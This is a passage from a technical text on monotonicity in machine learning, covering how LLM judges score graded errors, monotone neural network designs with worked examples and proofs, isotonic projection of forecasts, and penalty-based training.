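Scores sometimes stay flat because of the scale rather than the judge. On a scale from 1 to 5, a text that already scores 1 can't lose more points, however many errors the tester adds. Even a perfect judge must give at least two of six versions the same score, because the scale has only five scores. A tester should therefore start with a text that scores near the top and stop adding errors before the score reaches the bottom.

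ERRORQUAKE rates the severity of errors on nine levels, from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A scale this fine helps only if raters can use it. A wrong middle name is a 1, the wrong year for a major event is a 2, citing the wrong law is a 3, and inventing a court case is a 4. Higher scores mean worse errors, so the score must not fall as an error becomes more severe.

In a pilot study, a human rater reliably distinguished only six of the nine levels. The rater seldom used 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the language-model judges used them even less. A tester who makes an error half a point worse will therefore probably get the same score and learn little about the judge, so steps of a full point make a fairer test.

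Language-model judges also disagree about severity far more than people do. Wang measures agreement with the intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the answers. It was 0.37 for a single language-model judge and 0.66 for a single human rater. Suppose two answers differ in true severity by one standard deviation, a different rater scores each, and the errors are roughly normal. Ignoring ties, language models would put the answers in the wrong order about 29% of the time and people about 16%. Using the same judge for both answers removes the error caused by some judges being stricter than others.

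When Wang merged severity levels that raters can't distinguish, reducing nine levels to seven or five, the ranking of the models under test changed substantially. Its correlation with the original ranking was 0.43 with seven levels and 0.16 with five. Wang ranked the models by how quickly their errors become rarer as severity increases. That measure is unusually sensitive to how the levels are drawn, so a ranking by average severity might change less. Still, levels that are unreliable for a single answer can be informative over thousands of answers. A tester can take larger steps between versions without merging the levels on which the judge scores them.

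### The order of the rubric and the names of the scores

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept the texts the same and changed only how the prompt presented a five-point rubric, which describes what each score means. The table shows how often the score changed for two of their five judges on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 responses.

| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
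|---|---|---|
| List the levels from 5 down to 1 | 23.6% | 46.2% |
| List the levels in random order | 22.6% | 34.9% |
| Use letter grades instead of numbers | 18.2% | 30.5% |
| Use Roman numerals | 16.5% | 33.0% |
| Add a sample answer worth 5 points | 45.5% | 36.5% |

When GPT-4o's score changed after the list was reversed, the average change was 1.2 points. A judge might take off that much for an error, so comparing scores from two versions of the rubric can create or hide a reversal in the scores. Some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs, which can occur even at temperature zero, the setting the researchers used.

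No way of presenting the rubric was clearly best. Listing the levels from 5 down to 1 slightly improved GPT-4o's agreement with human scores on this benchmark, from a correlation of 0.57 to 0.58. On two other sets, where the standard was GPT-4.1's scores, the same order slightly lowered agreement. A tester can use any sensible rubric, provided that every version of the text gets the same one. Repeating the series with a second rubric would show whether a reversal comes from how the judge scores the errors or from the wording of the prompt.

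Judges are also biased towards particular scores. DeepSeek-V3 gave 5 points to more than half of the responses in two of the benchmarks, and GPT-4o tended towards 4. A judge that gives nearly everything a 5 may not lower the score until a text contains several errors. Sample answers can also bias scores. When the prompt included a sample worth between 1 and 4 points, several judges tended to give the other texts a similar score. A sample worth 5 points didn't have this effect and gave some of the best agreement with human scores, so it is the safer choice for testing whether scores fall as errors are added.

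## Neural networks that are monotone by construction

If a model receives the ordered quantity as a number, such as a dose or a count of convictions, its designer can rule out monotonicity violations in advance instead of testing for them after the model has given its answers. The guarantee covers every possible input, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. However, the simplest design can't represent many ordinary monotone curves, and most research on monotone networks is about ways around this limitation.

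### Non-negative weights

A neural network consists of layers of small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by *weights*, adds up the results together with a constant called the *bias*, and puts the sum through a fixed function called the *activation*. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ it computes

σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*),

where σ is the activation. Each layer passes its results to the next, and the last layer usually just adds up what it receives.

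Suppose that no weight is negative and that σ never falls as its argument rises. If one input rises and the others stay fixed, the weighted sum in each first-layer neuron can't fall, so the neuron's output can't fall either. Every neuron in the second layer then receives inputs that have risen or stayed the same, so its output can't fall. The same holds for each later layer, including the network's output. The biases may have either sign, because they don't change with the input.

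Training would normally push some weights below zero. To prevent this, designers let training adjust an unrestricted number *v* and use a non-negative function of *v* as the weight. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) give the absolute value and the square as typical choices in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*. If the output should fall as an input rises, the designer reverses the sign of that input.

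Inputs whose effect has no known direction can stay unconstrained. Only the weights on paths from a monotone input to the output have to be non-negative, so the first-layer weights on a patient's age can have either sign, while those on the dose must be non-negative. The unconstrained inputs can also pass through a separate unconstrained network before they are combined with the monotone ones.

Mikulincer and Reichman (2024) point out in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* that ordinary training may produce a non-monotone network even if the training data are monotone.

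### Why a ReLU network cannot level off

Many modern networks use an activation called ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero: ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*). Its output never falls as *z* rises, so the proof applies. But ReLU is also *convex*, meaning a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Adding up convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does taking the larger of a convex function and zero. In a ReLU network with non-negative weights, every unit in every layer therefore computes a convex function of the network's inputs.

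For a single input, this means the slope can never decrease. Suppose a drug has an effect of 0 at dose 0, 0.8 at dose 1 and 1 at dose 2, so the effect rises more slowly in the second half. If a convex function *f* is within *e* of all three values, then *f*(0) is at most *e* and *f*(2) is at most 1 + *e*. Convexity requires *f*(1) to be no higher than the average of *f*(0) and *f*(2), which is at most 0.5 + *e*. Since *f*(1) must also be at least 0.8 − *e*, the error *e* is at least 0.15, however many neurons, layers or training examples are used. The line 0.15 + *x*/2 achieves this minimum, missing each point by exactly 0.15.

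Mikulincer and Reichman give the example of √*x* between 0 and 1, which every such network misses by at least 1/8 at some point. By the same calculation, the largest error is at least half the gap between √*x* and the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). At *x* = 1/4, the square root is 1/2 and the line is at 1/4, so half the gap is 1/8.

The problem affects most dose-response curves, including the Emax curve, because a convex function that has started to rise can never level off. Squeezing the output between 0 and 1 in a final step doesn't fix this, because the usual squeezing function leaves the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), convex. On the simplest Emax curve, the log-odds of the share of the maximum effect are log *D* − log *ED*₅₀, which is concave in the dose *D*. Using the logarithm of the dose as the input would make these log-odds a straight line, but the designer would have to know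 the curve's shape beforehand.

Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. The function 0.8 × ReLU(*x*) − 0.6 × ReLU(*x* − 1) fits all three points and never falls, although one of its weights is negative. Requiring non-negative weights excludes this function along with those that fall. The table shows how six other designs can represent the same points exactly.

| Design | A formula that fits (0, 0), (1, 0.8) and (2, 1) |
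|---|---|
| Convex and concave activations | 0.6 + 0.2 × max(0, *x*) + 0.6 × min(0, *x* − 1) |
| Non-positive weights | 1 − 0.2 × max(0, 2 − *x*) − 0.6 × max(0, 1 − *x*) |
| Minimum of rising lines | min(0.8*x*, 0.6 + 0.2*x*) |
| Integral of a positive function | The area from 0 to *x* under a curve of height 0.8 up to 1 and 0.2 after it |
| Bounded slope plus a linear term | 0.3 × (1 − \|*x* − 1\|) + *x*/2 |
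| Running total | 0, then 0 + 0.8, then 0.8 + 0.2 |

### Steps, and how many layers they need

An older solution is to use a bounded activation, one that is flat at both ends, such as the sigmoid 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ). Bounded activations are neither convex nor concave, so they remove the restriction, but they make training harder. Suppose a neuron has 100 inputs of 0.5 each. In an ordinary network, positive and negative weights largely cancel. If all the weights are positive and average 0.5, the sum is 25, where the sigmoid's slope is about 10⁻¹¹. Training relies on slopes, so it hardly changes this neuron. A network built from bounded activations also has bounded output, which suits a probability but not a trend that continues beyond the training data.

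Theorists usually study the extreme case, a *threshold* activation that jumps from 0 to 1 when its argument reaches zero. One hidden layer of threshold neurons can fit any rising data with a single input, because each neuron adds a step, but it can't fit all such data with two inputs.

Take two drugs that work only together. The effect is 0 at doses (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and 1 at doses (1, 1). These values break no order, since (1, 1) is comparable only with (0, 0). A hidden neuron with non-negative weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ receives 2*w*₁ and 2*w*₂ from the two single drugs and *w*₁ + *w*₂ from the combination, plus its bias each time. The larger of 2*w*₁ and 2*w*₂ is at least *w*₁ + *w*₂, and the smaller is at least 0. The neuron's outputs for the two single drugs therefore add up to at least its outputs for the combination and for no drug. Adding neurons with non-negative weights preserves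 this, so the network *N* satisfies

*N*(2, 0) + *N*(0, 2) ≥ *N*(1, 1) + *N*(0, 0).

Fitting the data exactly would require 0 + 0 ≥ 1 + 0, which is false. Any network with one hidden layer must therefore miss at least one of the four values by 0.25 or more, whatever non-decreasing activation it uses. Mikulincer and Reichman use the last three points to prove the result for networks whose output layer adds no constant. Including the point (0, 0) extends it to networks that do add one.

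They also prove that four layers, counting the output layer, are always enough. For *n* data points with *d* inputs, *dn* + 2*n* threshold neurons can match every point exactly. One construction of this size works as follows.

1. In the first layer, *d* neurons for each data point check whether the new input is at least as high as that point in each coordinate.
2. In the second layer, one neuron per point turns on if all *d* checks succeed, so it detects dominance.
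3. In the third layer, the points are in order of their outputs, and neuron *i* turns on if the new input dominates point *i* or any point after it.
4. The output layer starts from the lowest output and adds the increase from each point to the next whenever the matching neuron is on.

All the weights are non-negative. For the two drugs, the first layer checks whether each dose is at least 1, and the second layer checks whether both are. An earlier construction by Daniels and Velikova needed one more layer than the number of inputs. When Mikulincer and Reichman wrote, it was still unknown whether three layers suffice in general.

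A monotone network with few layers may still need many neurons. To stay within ε of a monotone function of *d* inputs between 0 and 1, Mikulincer and Reichman's theorem uses (*d* + 2)(*L*√*d*/ε)ᵈ neurons, where *L* is the function's maximum slope. With *L* = 1 and an error of 0.1, that is 800 neurons for two inputs and about 10¹⁶ for ten. This number is always sufficient and often far more than necessary. But they also construct a monotone function for which any monotone threshold network with an error below 1/2 needs a number of neurons that grows exponentially with a power of *d*. An ordinary threshold network, which can use negative weights, can approximate the same function to any fixed accuracy with only polynomially many neurons. The result builds on earlier work on logic circuits, where forbidding negation can make a monotone function far harder to compute.

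### ReLU and its reflection

Rotating the graph of ReLU by 180 degrees around the origin gives −ReLU(−*z*) = min(0, *z*), which rises up to zero and is flat afterwards. This function is *concave*, meaning that its slope never increases. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023) divide the neurons of each layer among a convex activation such as ReLU, its concave reflection, and a bounded activation. With non-negative weights the network stays monotone, but its slope can now increase in some places and decrease in others.

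Their proof that the network can approximate any monotone function relies on the bounded neurons alone. Sartor and colleagues show that these may be unnecessary, because ReLU and its reflection can build a step between them. The function

max(0, 1 + min(0, *ax* − 0.5))

is 0 up to *x* = −0.5/*a* and 1 from *x* = 0.5/*a*, so with *a* = 100 it climbs from 0 to 1 within a hundredth of a unit. Replacing every threshold neuron with such a pair leads to eight layers. A more careful proof by Sartor and colleagues brings this back to four, provided that the three hidden layers alternate between activations that are flat on the left and activations that are flat on the right.

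The same idea leads to a simple network in which every weight is zero or negative and every activation is an ordinary ReLU. A layer with non-positive weights reverses the order of its inputs, and a second one restores it, so the output of four such layers never falls as an input rises. The sign changes also make the layers alternate between ReLU and its reflection. If a neuron computes ReLU(−*z*) and its outgoing weight is −1, it contributes −ReLU(−*z*), which is the reflected ReLU. Half of the layers therefore act as if they had non-negative weights and the reflected activation. Sartor and colleagues prove that such networks can approximate any monotone function if they have at least four layers, whereas ReLU networks with non-negative weights can compute only convex functions at any depth.

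They also propose a network in which the sign of each weight determines the activation. The weights can then remain unrestricted during training, and the designer needn't decide in advance how many neurons get each activation. They report that it compares favourably with earlier monotone networks. In all of these designs, free inputs can still enter through an unconstrained network.

### Minima of maxima, and boxes with two corners that matter

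Sill (1998) avoided activations altogether. His network calculates many sloping planes, sorts them into groups, takes the highest plane in each group and then the lowest of these maxima:

*f*(*x*) = minⱼ maxₖ (*w*ⱼₖ · *x* + *b*ⱼₖ), with no negative weights.

If every plane rises with an input, so do the maxima and the minimum. Maxima bend the function upwards and minima bend it downwards, and Sill proved that the combination can approximate any continuous monotone function. For the two drugs that work only together, min(*x*₁, *x*₂) gives all four effects exactly. To leave an input unconstrained, the designer allows its weights to have either sign. One drawback is that a single plane determines the output for each example, so training on that example adjusts only that plane.

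Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026), in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, extend this design. Their *max-monotone network* puts each maximum through its own small monotone network before taking the minimum:

*N*(*x*) = minⱼ *N*ⱼ(*g*ⱼ(*x*)).

Here *g*₀(*x*) is the largest input, every other *g*ⱼ(*x*) is the maximum of several rising planes, and each *N*ⱼ is a network with one input and non-negative weights. The curves *N*ⱼ let the function bend without a separate plane for every change in slope. Alavi and colleagues prove that these networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes. As defined, the network is monotone in all its inputs.

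Monotonicity also makes a network much easier to check. Suppose a court knows only that a defendant has between two and four previous convictions and stole between $10,000 and $50,000. A monotone risk score is lowest at two convictions and $10,000 and highest at four convictions and $50,000, so two calculations bound the score for every case in between. An ordinary network could reach its highest score anywhere in those ranges. With 100 inputs, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of endpoints, but bounding a monotone score still takes only two calculations, one with every input at its lowest value and one with every input at its highest. If the score isn't constrained to be monotone in some input, the bounds hold only for one value of that input at a time.

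Alavi and colleagues use this to prove that a system such as a road network never enters an unsafe state. They look for a *barrier certificate*, a function *B* that is low wherever the system can start and high wherever it is unsafe, and that never crosses a dividing value δ from below as the system runs. They cover the possible states with boxes and make three checks, given here for a single time step:

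- For boxes of starting states, *B* must be low enough at the top corner.
- For boxes of unsafe states, *B* must be high enough at the bottom corner.
- For every box whose bottom corner has a *B* of at most δ, *B* must still be at most δ after the system takes one step from the top corner.

The third check covers every state in the box only if the system itself is monotone, meaning that heavier traffic now never leads to lighter traffic later. In that case, no state in the box can lead to a higher *B* than the top corner.

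With this method, they certified a model of a freeway with 1,000 sections, in which traffic densities start at 5 or below and must never exceed 40. The certification took 151,001 simulator runs and an average of 542 seconds. On a standard model of interacting populations, the number of runs grew from 9 with two variables to 107 with 100. One rival method converged with two variables but not within 12 hours with three or more.

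The rival methods didn't use the systems' monotonicity, so the comparison measures the value of that knowledge rather than of this particular network. The proof assumes monotonicity, so the certificate may be wrong if some road section violates it, for instance because drivers divert when traffic is heavy. The proof also requires that any state above an unsafe one in the order is unsafe too. This is true of traffic jams and overdoses, but not of blood sugar, which is dangerous when too high or too low.

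### Integrals and bounded slopes

Another approach leaves the weights alone and controls the slope of the output. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019) train an unrestricted network *g* whose last step makes its output positive, and then integrate it:

*F*(*t*, *x*) = *c*(*x*) + ∫₀ᵗ *g*(*s*, *x*) d*s*.

The slope of *F* in *t* is *g*, which stays above zero, so *F* always rises with *t*. The free inputs *x* can affect both the starting value *c* and the slope *g* in any way. Since *g* can rise and fall above zero, *F* can bend in either direction.

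However, every prediction requires an integral, which a computer can usually only approximate, but the guarantee strictly applies only to the exact value. Each integral also handles just one monotone input. Summing two integrals, one for each drug, would fail on the drugs that work only together, because a sum of two separate rising curves satisfies the same inequality as a network with one hidden layer.

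Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, start with a network *g* whose slope in each input stays between −λ and λ. They then add a straight line for every monotone input:

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) + λ × (the sum of the monotone inputs).

The slope of *f* in a monotone input is the slope of *g* plus λ, so it lies between 0 and 2λ. Free inputs get no added term, so the output can rise or fall with them at a slope of up to λ. In the three-point example with λ = 0.5, subtracting *x*/2 leaves *g* to fit the values 0, 0.3 and 0. This requires slopes of 0.3 and −0.3, well within the limits of ±0.5.

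The limit has to apply to each input separately. For *f* to be flat in two monotone inputs at once, both slopes of *g* must be −λ, which makes the ordinary length of its slope vector √2 × λ. A limit of λ on that length would force *f* to keep rising. Nolte and colleagues restrict the sizes of the weights so that each slope is bounded individually. They also replace ReLU with an activation that sorts small groups of numbers, because ReLU networks under such a limit lose too much slope from layer to layer and, at the tightest setting, can't reproduce the absolute value |*x*|.

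A steepness limit makes the network robust, since a small change in an input can't change the output much, but it also rules out sharp jumps. With λ = 0.3, *f* could rise by at most 0.6 between doses 0 and 1, where the effect rises by 0.8.

Nolte and colleagues designed the network for the LHCb experiment at CERN. Its detectors produce far more data than anyone can store, so software has to select which collisions to keep in real time. The particles of interest typically travel about a centimetre before decaying, and their fragments have large sideways momentum. Some uninteresting events also have extreme values of both, often because of instrument faults, and the simulated training data label these as background. An unconstrained network could therefore learn to discard extreme events, including any caused by undiscovered physics. The monotonicity constraint ensures that increasing the distance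 travelled or the sideways momentum never lowers an event's score if everything else is equal. This constraint reflects which events the physicists want to keep, even though the training data label some of them as background.

### Running totals

If the ordered quantity takes only a few values, such as five deadlines, the network can produce all the forecasts at once. It calculates a non-negative number for each deadline, and the forecast for a deadline is the sum of the numbers up to and including that one. If the numbers for the five deadlines are 10%, 10%, 15%, 0% and 15%, the forecasts are 10%, 20%, 35%, 35% and 50%. Everything before the addition can be an ordinary network, so the other inputs are unconstrained. To keep the total from exceeding 100%, the designer can include a number for "never" and scale all the numbers to add up to 100%.

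De Mathelin and colleagues build their predictions of tumour-cell survival this way, with 100 dose levels. For each drug, their network produces 100 steps, takes running totals of their absolute values, scales the totals to lie between 0 and 1 and smooths the result. In the printed formula, the totals rise along the list of doses, so the list has to run from the highest dose to the lowest for survival to fall with the dose. They produce up to 30 such curves per drug, multiply each curve for one drug by the matching curve for the other, and add up the products. Because the curves are non-negative and run in the same direction, the prediction is monotone in both doses. Multiplying the curves also lets the effect of one drug depend on the dose of the other, which a sum of separate curves would not.

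A running total guarantees the order only at the levels the designer chose. A forecast for a date in between needs another rule, such as drawing a straight line between neighbouring totals.

### What the constraint adds in practice

In some applications, the constraint mainly makes the output a valid probability. Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, model how soon intensive-care staff will order a patient's next laboratory test. An unrestricted network condenses the patient's earlier results into a list of numbers *h*, and a monotone network *I* combines them with the time *t*. The chance of another test by time *t* is

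1 − exp(−*I*(*h*, *t*)).

*I* never falls as *t* grows, so this probability never falls either. Squaring the weights of *I* also makes it monotone in *h*, but this hardly restricts the model, because the first network can turn the patient's data into *h* in any way. The slope of *I* in *t* is the hazard, which software can calculate exactly, so training needs no numerical integration.

Softplus, log(1 + *e*ᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU and is also convex. If every layer of *I* used it, *I* would be convex in time and the hazard could never fall. Such a model couldn't represent a ward that usually repeats a test after six hours and, if it hasn't done so by then, probably won't. Besides never decreasing, *I* should be zero at time zero, when no time has passed, but the final softplus layer that Jeanselme and colleagues use to keep *I* positive makes it greater than zero there.

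Their experiments compare different ways of using the timing of tests, and the differences in how well these predict survival are unrelated to the constraint. De Mathelin and colleagues likewise don't report how their model performs without the constraint. Measuring what a constraint adds requires training the same network with and without it.

In *Efficient and Scalable Estimation of Distributional Treatment Effects with Multi-Task Neural Networks*, Hirata, Byambadalai and colleagues (2025) compare networks with and without a monotonicity constraint. They study randomised experiments and estimate how a treatment changes the share of people whose outcome is at most *y*, for many values of *y*. A network predicts these shares from what researchers knew about each person beforehand, and the predictions help to remove chance differences between the groups. The constrained version uses a running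 total, since the share at or below *y* can't fall as *y* rises.

| Data | Result without the constraint | Effect of adding the constraint |
|---|---|---|
| 500 simulated experiments with 1,000 people each | Squared error 50% to 65% lower than with raw shares, for both versions together | A small further improvement |
| Messages to reduce household water use | Standard error up to 30% lower than with raw shares, for the proposed approach | Slightly smaller errors at high consumption, but "not significant" |
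| Promotion on a Japanese streaming service, 4,311,905 users | Standard error up to 16% lower than with raw shares, for both versions together | No separate gain reported |

In the simulation, linear regression or a separate network for each value of *y* cut the squared error by 12% to 50%. Training one network on all the values together reduced the error further, and improved the network's predictions more than the constraint did. The constraint added little computing time, about 14% in the streaming experiment and 2% in the water experiment.

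It makes sense that the constraint adds little when data are plentiful, because it can improve a prediction only where an unconstrained network would have broken the order. In the earlier example of noisy forecasts 5 points apart, an error of 3 points reversed about 12% of pairs. With a hundred times as much data, that error would typically shrink to 0.3 points, and almost no pairs would be reversed. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, so they don't establish that sample size explains the pattern.

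A monotone component doesn't guarantee a monotone final answer, either. Hirata and colleagues calculate the share at or below *y* in a treatment group as

observed share in the group + average prediction for everyone − average prediction for the group.

The published estimate can violate the constraint even though the network satisfies it. None of the three terms falls as *y* rises, but the formula subtracts the last one. If nobody in the group has an outcome between 10 and 11, the observed share stays the same over that range, and the estimate falls if the average prediction rises more for the group than for everyone.

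Simulations by Chen, Cheng and Fang (2026), in *Debiased Machine Learning*, give more encouraging evidence. They use neural networks to help estimate quantities such as average treatment effects. Adding shape constraints improved both the estimates and their confidence intervals overall, and adding more constraints helped more. The constraints include convexity as well as monotonicity, so the gains are not all due to monotonicity. Researchers also know that the constraints are true in a simulation.

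If a monotonicity constraint is false, more data cannot remove the error it causes. The painkiller discussed earlier has a net benefit, after subtracting side effects, of 28 points at 400 milligrams and about 5 at 1,600. A model whose prediction cannot fall as the dose rises has to predict at least as much benefit at 1,600 as at 400, so at least one of the two predictions is off by 11.5 points or more. An unconstrained network could learn the decline from the data.

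The case for building in a constraint is strongest where data are missing. Nolte and colleagues trained constrained and unconstrained networks on noisy points from a rising curve, leaving gaps in the data. Outside the range of the data, the unconstrained networks rose or fell unpredictably, while the constrained ones never fell. The constraint doesn't make these predictions accurate, since a curve that never falls can still rise far too steeply or hardly at all.

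### Severity described in prose

Each of these designs needs the ordered quantity to be a number in a known place, either an input such as the dose or a position in a list of outputs. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers. Changing "hit him once" to "hit him forty times" raises some of those numbers and lowers others. No single input measures the severity of the assault, so a designer cannot make the punishment rise with severity by fixing the sign of a weight.

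A designer could leave the early layers unconstrained and make only the later ones monotone. Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) built such a network, *MonoNet*, for tabular data. Its output is monotone in the values of one hidden layer, but those values can depend on the original inputs in any way. They note that the design can therefore approximate anything an ordinary network can, including functions that violate every order a tester might care about. When they trained it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, one hidden value was high mostly for women who had never married and low mostly for married men. The design guaranteed that predicted income would fall as this value rose, but nobody had chosen what the value would measure. In a model that reads court files, a hidden value might likewise track severity in most cases and something else in the rest.

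Another option is to split the task between two models. A language model reads the file and fills in a form with the number of convictions, the value of the stolen goods and the degree of injury, and a small monotone network calculates the sentence from the form. More serious entries can then never lead to a shorter sentence. But the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in filling in the form. If the language model records a broken jaw as a minor injury because the report describes it in dry medical terms, that assault can still get a shorter sentence than a less serious one.

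Forecasts with several deadlines are easier, because the dates are already numbers. A language model's internal summary of a question could feed a running total that produces the probabilities for 2028, 2030 and 2035 together, so that a later date never gets a lower probability than an earlier one. This works only if all three come from the same summary. When someone asks about 2030 in one chat and 2035 in another, the model forms a new summary each time, and the probability for 2035 can be lower than the one for 2030.

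## Correcting forecasts afterwards and training with penalties

When a model's design can't prevent it from violating monotonicity, users can correct its forecasts afterwards, and developers can train it to make fewer such errors. A correction always puts the forecasts in the right order, but it uses only the numbers. Training can also use the reasoning behind the numbers, but it doesn't guarantee the right order on questions the model hasn't seen.

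### Isotonic projection

*Isotonic projection* replaces a set of numbers with the closest set in the required order, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. If the series 10%, 20%, 40%, 30% and 50% should never decrease, only the 40% and the 30% conflict. The projection changes both to 35% and leaves the rest unchanged. The two forecasts have to take the same value, and the average of a group of numbers is the value with the smallest sum of squared distances to them.

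The usual way to find the projection is the *pool-adjacent-violators algorithm*. Yang and Barber (2017) credit it to Barlow and co-authors in *Contraction and uniform convergence of isotonic regression*. The algorithm works through the series from left to right. When a forecast is lower than the one before it, the algorithm pools the two, replacing each with their average. If this average is lower than the forecast before the pool, the algorithm adds that forecast to the pool and averages again.

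| Step | Forecasts for five dates (%) |
|---|---|
| Start | 30, 50, 20, 10, 60 |
| Pool 50 and 20 | 30, 35, 35, 10, 60 |
| Add the 10 | 30, 26.7, 26.7, 26.7, 60 |
| Add the 30 | 27.5, 27.5, 27.5, 27.5, 60 |

The opening forecast of 30% changes even though it was below its neighbour, because the next three forecasts average less than 30%.

Pooling neighbours works for a single chain. Questions with both a deadline and a threshold form only a partial order, so one forecast can conflict with several others. Suppose a forecaster gives these chances that unemployment will pass a certain level:

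| Level | By 2028 | By 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 60% |
| 6% | 40% | 35% |

Passing 6% by 2028 implies the other three events, so its 40% forecast is too high given the 20% and 35% forecasts for two of them. *Isotonic regression with unknown permutations* (2020) uses a standard formula that covers such cases. For an event that implies all the others, the projected value is the lowest average forecast of any group that includes this event and every event that implies a member of the group. The average is 40% for the 40% alone, 30% with the 20% added, 37.5% with the 35% added instead, and more than 30% for the larger groups. The projection therefore sets both the 40% and the 20% to 30% and leaves the 35% and the 60% unchanged.

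### Why the total error cannot grow

Yuan and colleagues use an example to argue that projection can do harm. A forecaster gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The projection changes both forecasts to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the projection makes the forecast for the 1% margin worse, because it was already exactly right.

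But the correction reduces the squared error of the forecast for the 5% margin by more than it increases that of the other forecast. The total falls from 0² + 0.20² = 0.040 to 0.05² + 0.15² = 0.025. Projection never increases this total if the true probabilities are in the required order.

To see why, treat a set of forecasts as a point in space, with one coordinate for each question. The points whose coordinates are in the right order form a convex region *K*, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Let *x* be the original forecasts, *π* their projection onto *K*, and *y* the true probabilities, which lie in *K*. A dot between two lists means multiplying them item by item and adding the products.

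1. Starting at *π* and moving a fraction *t* of the way towards *y* leads to another point in *K*. Its squared distance from *x* is |*x* − *π*|² − 2*t*(*x* − *π*)·(*y* − *π*) + *t*²|*y* − *π*|².
2. If (*x* − *π*)·(*y* − *π*) were positive, a small enough step would lead to a point closer to *x* than *π* is. That is impossible, because *π* is the closest point in *K*. The product is therefore zero or negative.
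3. Since *x* − *y* = (*x* − *π*) + (*π* − *y*), squaring gives |*x* − *y*|² = |*x* − *π*|² + |*π* − *y*|² − 2(*x* − *π*)·(*y* − *π*). The last term can't reduce the total, so |*π* − *y*|² ≤ |*x* − *y*|² − |*x* − *π*|².

The inequality in step 2 holds for every *y* in *K* only if *π* is the projection. *Iterative Isotonic Regression* (2013) uses this inequality as the starting point for its proofs. Step 3 shows that the total squared error falls by at least the sum of the squared changes. In the election example, both forecasts moved by 0.05, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.005, and the actual reduction was 0.015.

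The proof also works if *y* stands for the outcomes, coded 0 or 1, instead of the true probabilities, which nobody observes. The outcomes of nested events are always in order, so they lie in *K*. The projection therefore lowers the combined Brier score of the two forecasts whatever the outcomes are.

| Candidate's result | Total squared error of 0.40 and 0.50 | Total squared error of 0.45 and 0.45 |
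|---|---|---|
| Wins by at least 5% | 0.610 | 0.605 |
| Wins by at least 1% but less than 5% | 0.610 | 0.505 |
| Wins by less than 1% or loses | 0.410 | 0.405 |

Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove a more general result for *proper* scoring rules, which give forecasters their best expected score when they state the probabilities they believe. Under any such rule, every set of forecasts that breaks the laws of probability has a consistent replacement that scores better in every possible case, and a consistent set has no such replacement. Their proof uses a different measure of distance for each rule, such as squared distance for the Brier score. For a logarithmic score, the closest replacement for a reversed pair averages the log-odds, which turns forecasts of 11% and 1% into 3.4% each, instead of the 6% that squared distance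 gives.

The guarantee covers only the total, but individual forecasts also have some protection. Yang and Barber prove that the correction can't increase the largest single error if the true values are in order. In the election example, that error falls from 0.20 to 0.15. They also show that no forecast moves by more than the largest drop in the series. *Isotonic regression with unknown permutations* extends the result about the largest error to partial orders.

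All of this assumes the order is correct. If the order is wrong, as it would be for the net benefit of the painkiller with side effects, projection can make accurate figures worse.

Projection can also reduce noise in a long series. Yang and Barber cite results showing that for steadily rising series with independent errors, the typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of points, so a forecaster would need eight times as many dates to halve the error. Language models repeat some errors on every run, and those don't average out.

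The projection moves both election forecasts by the same amount because no one can tell from the numbers alone which is better. Someone who trusts the forecast for the 1% margin three times as much can use a weighted average, which gives 0.425. But choosing the weights requires other information, such as the evidence behind each forecast.

### Training with a penalty

Training adjusts a model to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how bad its outputs are. A penalty adds a term to the loss that grows with the size of the violations. The hinge penalty is the mean hinge violation, or average drop between neighbouring forecasts, multiplied by a weight λ. The weight determines how much a violation counts compared with the rest of the loss. The election example shows its effect. Let *b* be the forecast for the broader event, winning by at least 1%, and *n* the forecast for the narrower one.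 Suppose the rest of the loss pulls *b* towards 0.40 and *n* towards 0.50, so that the full loss is

(*b* − 0.40)² + (*n* − 0.50)² + λ × max(0, *n* − *b*).

The table shows the values of *b* and *n* that minimise this loss, and the values that minimise it if the penalty uses the squared gap instead.

| Weight λ | Hinge penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 and 0.500 | 0.400 and 0.500 |
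| 0.05 | 0.425 and 0.475 | 0.405 and 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.450 and 0.450 | 0.408 and 0.492 |
| 1 | 0.450 and 0.450 | 0.433 and 0.467 |
| 10 | 0.450 and 0.450 | 0.448 and 0.452 |

A hinge penalty with a weight of 0.1 is enough to restore the order, and the result is the isotonic projection. A squared penalty becomes weaker as the gap closes, so no finite weight removes the violation completely.

A real network can't adjust each pair separately, because the same internal weights produce all its forecasts. Violations remain if λ is too low, but if it is too high, the network may learn to give nearly the same forecast for every date, which satisfies the constraint but provides little information.

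Another limitation is that training can compute the penalty only at particular inputs. Sartor and colleagues point out that developers usually apply it to the training data, so predictions may break the required order for inputs unlike those data. Predictions can also break the order between training inputs. Suppose a network predicts that a dose of *d* hundred milligrams will have an effect of *d* + 0.5 × sin(2π*d*), and that training penalises falling predictions only at 0, 100, 200 and 300 milligrams. The predictions there are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the curve is rising at all four doses, so the penalty is zero. But the predicted effect falls from 0.75 at 25 milligrams to 0.25 at 75 milligrams.

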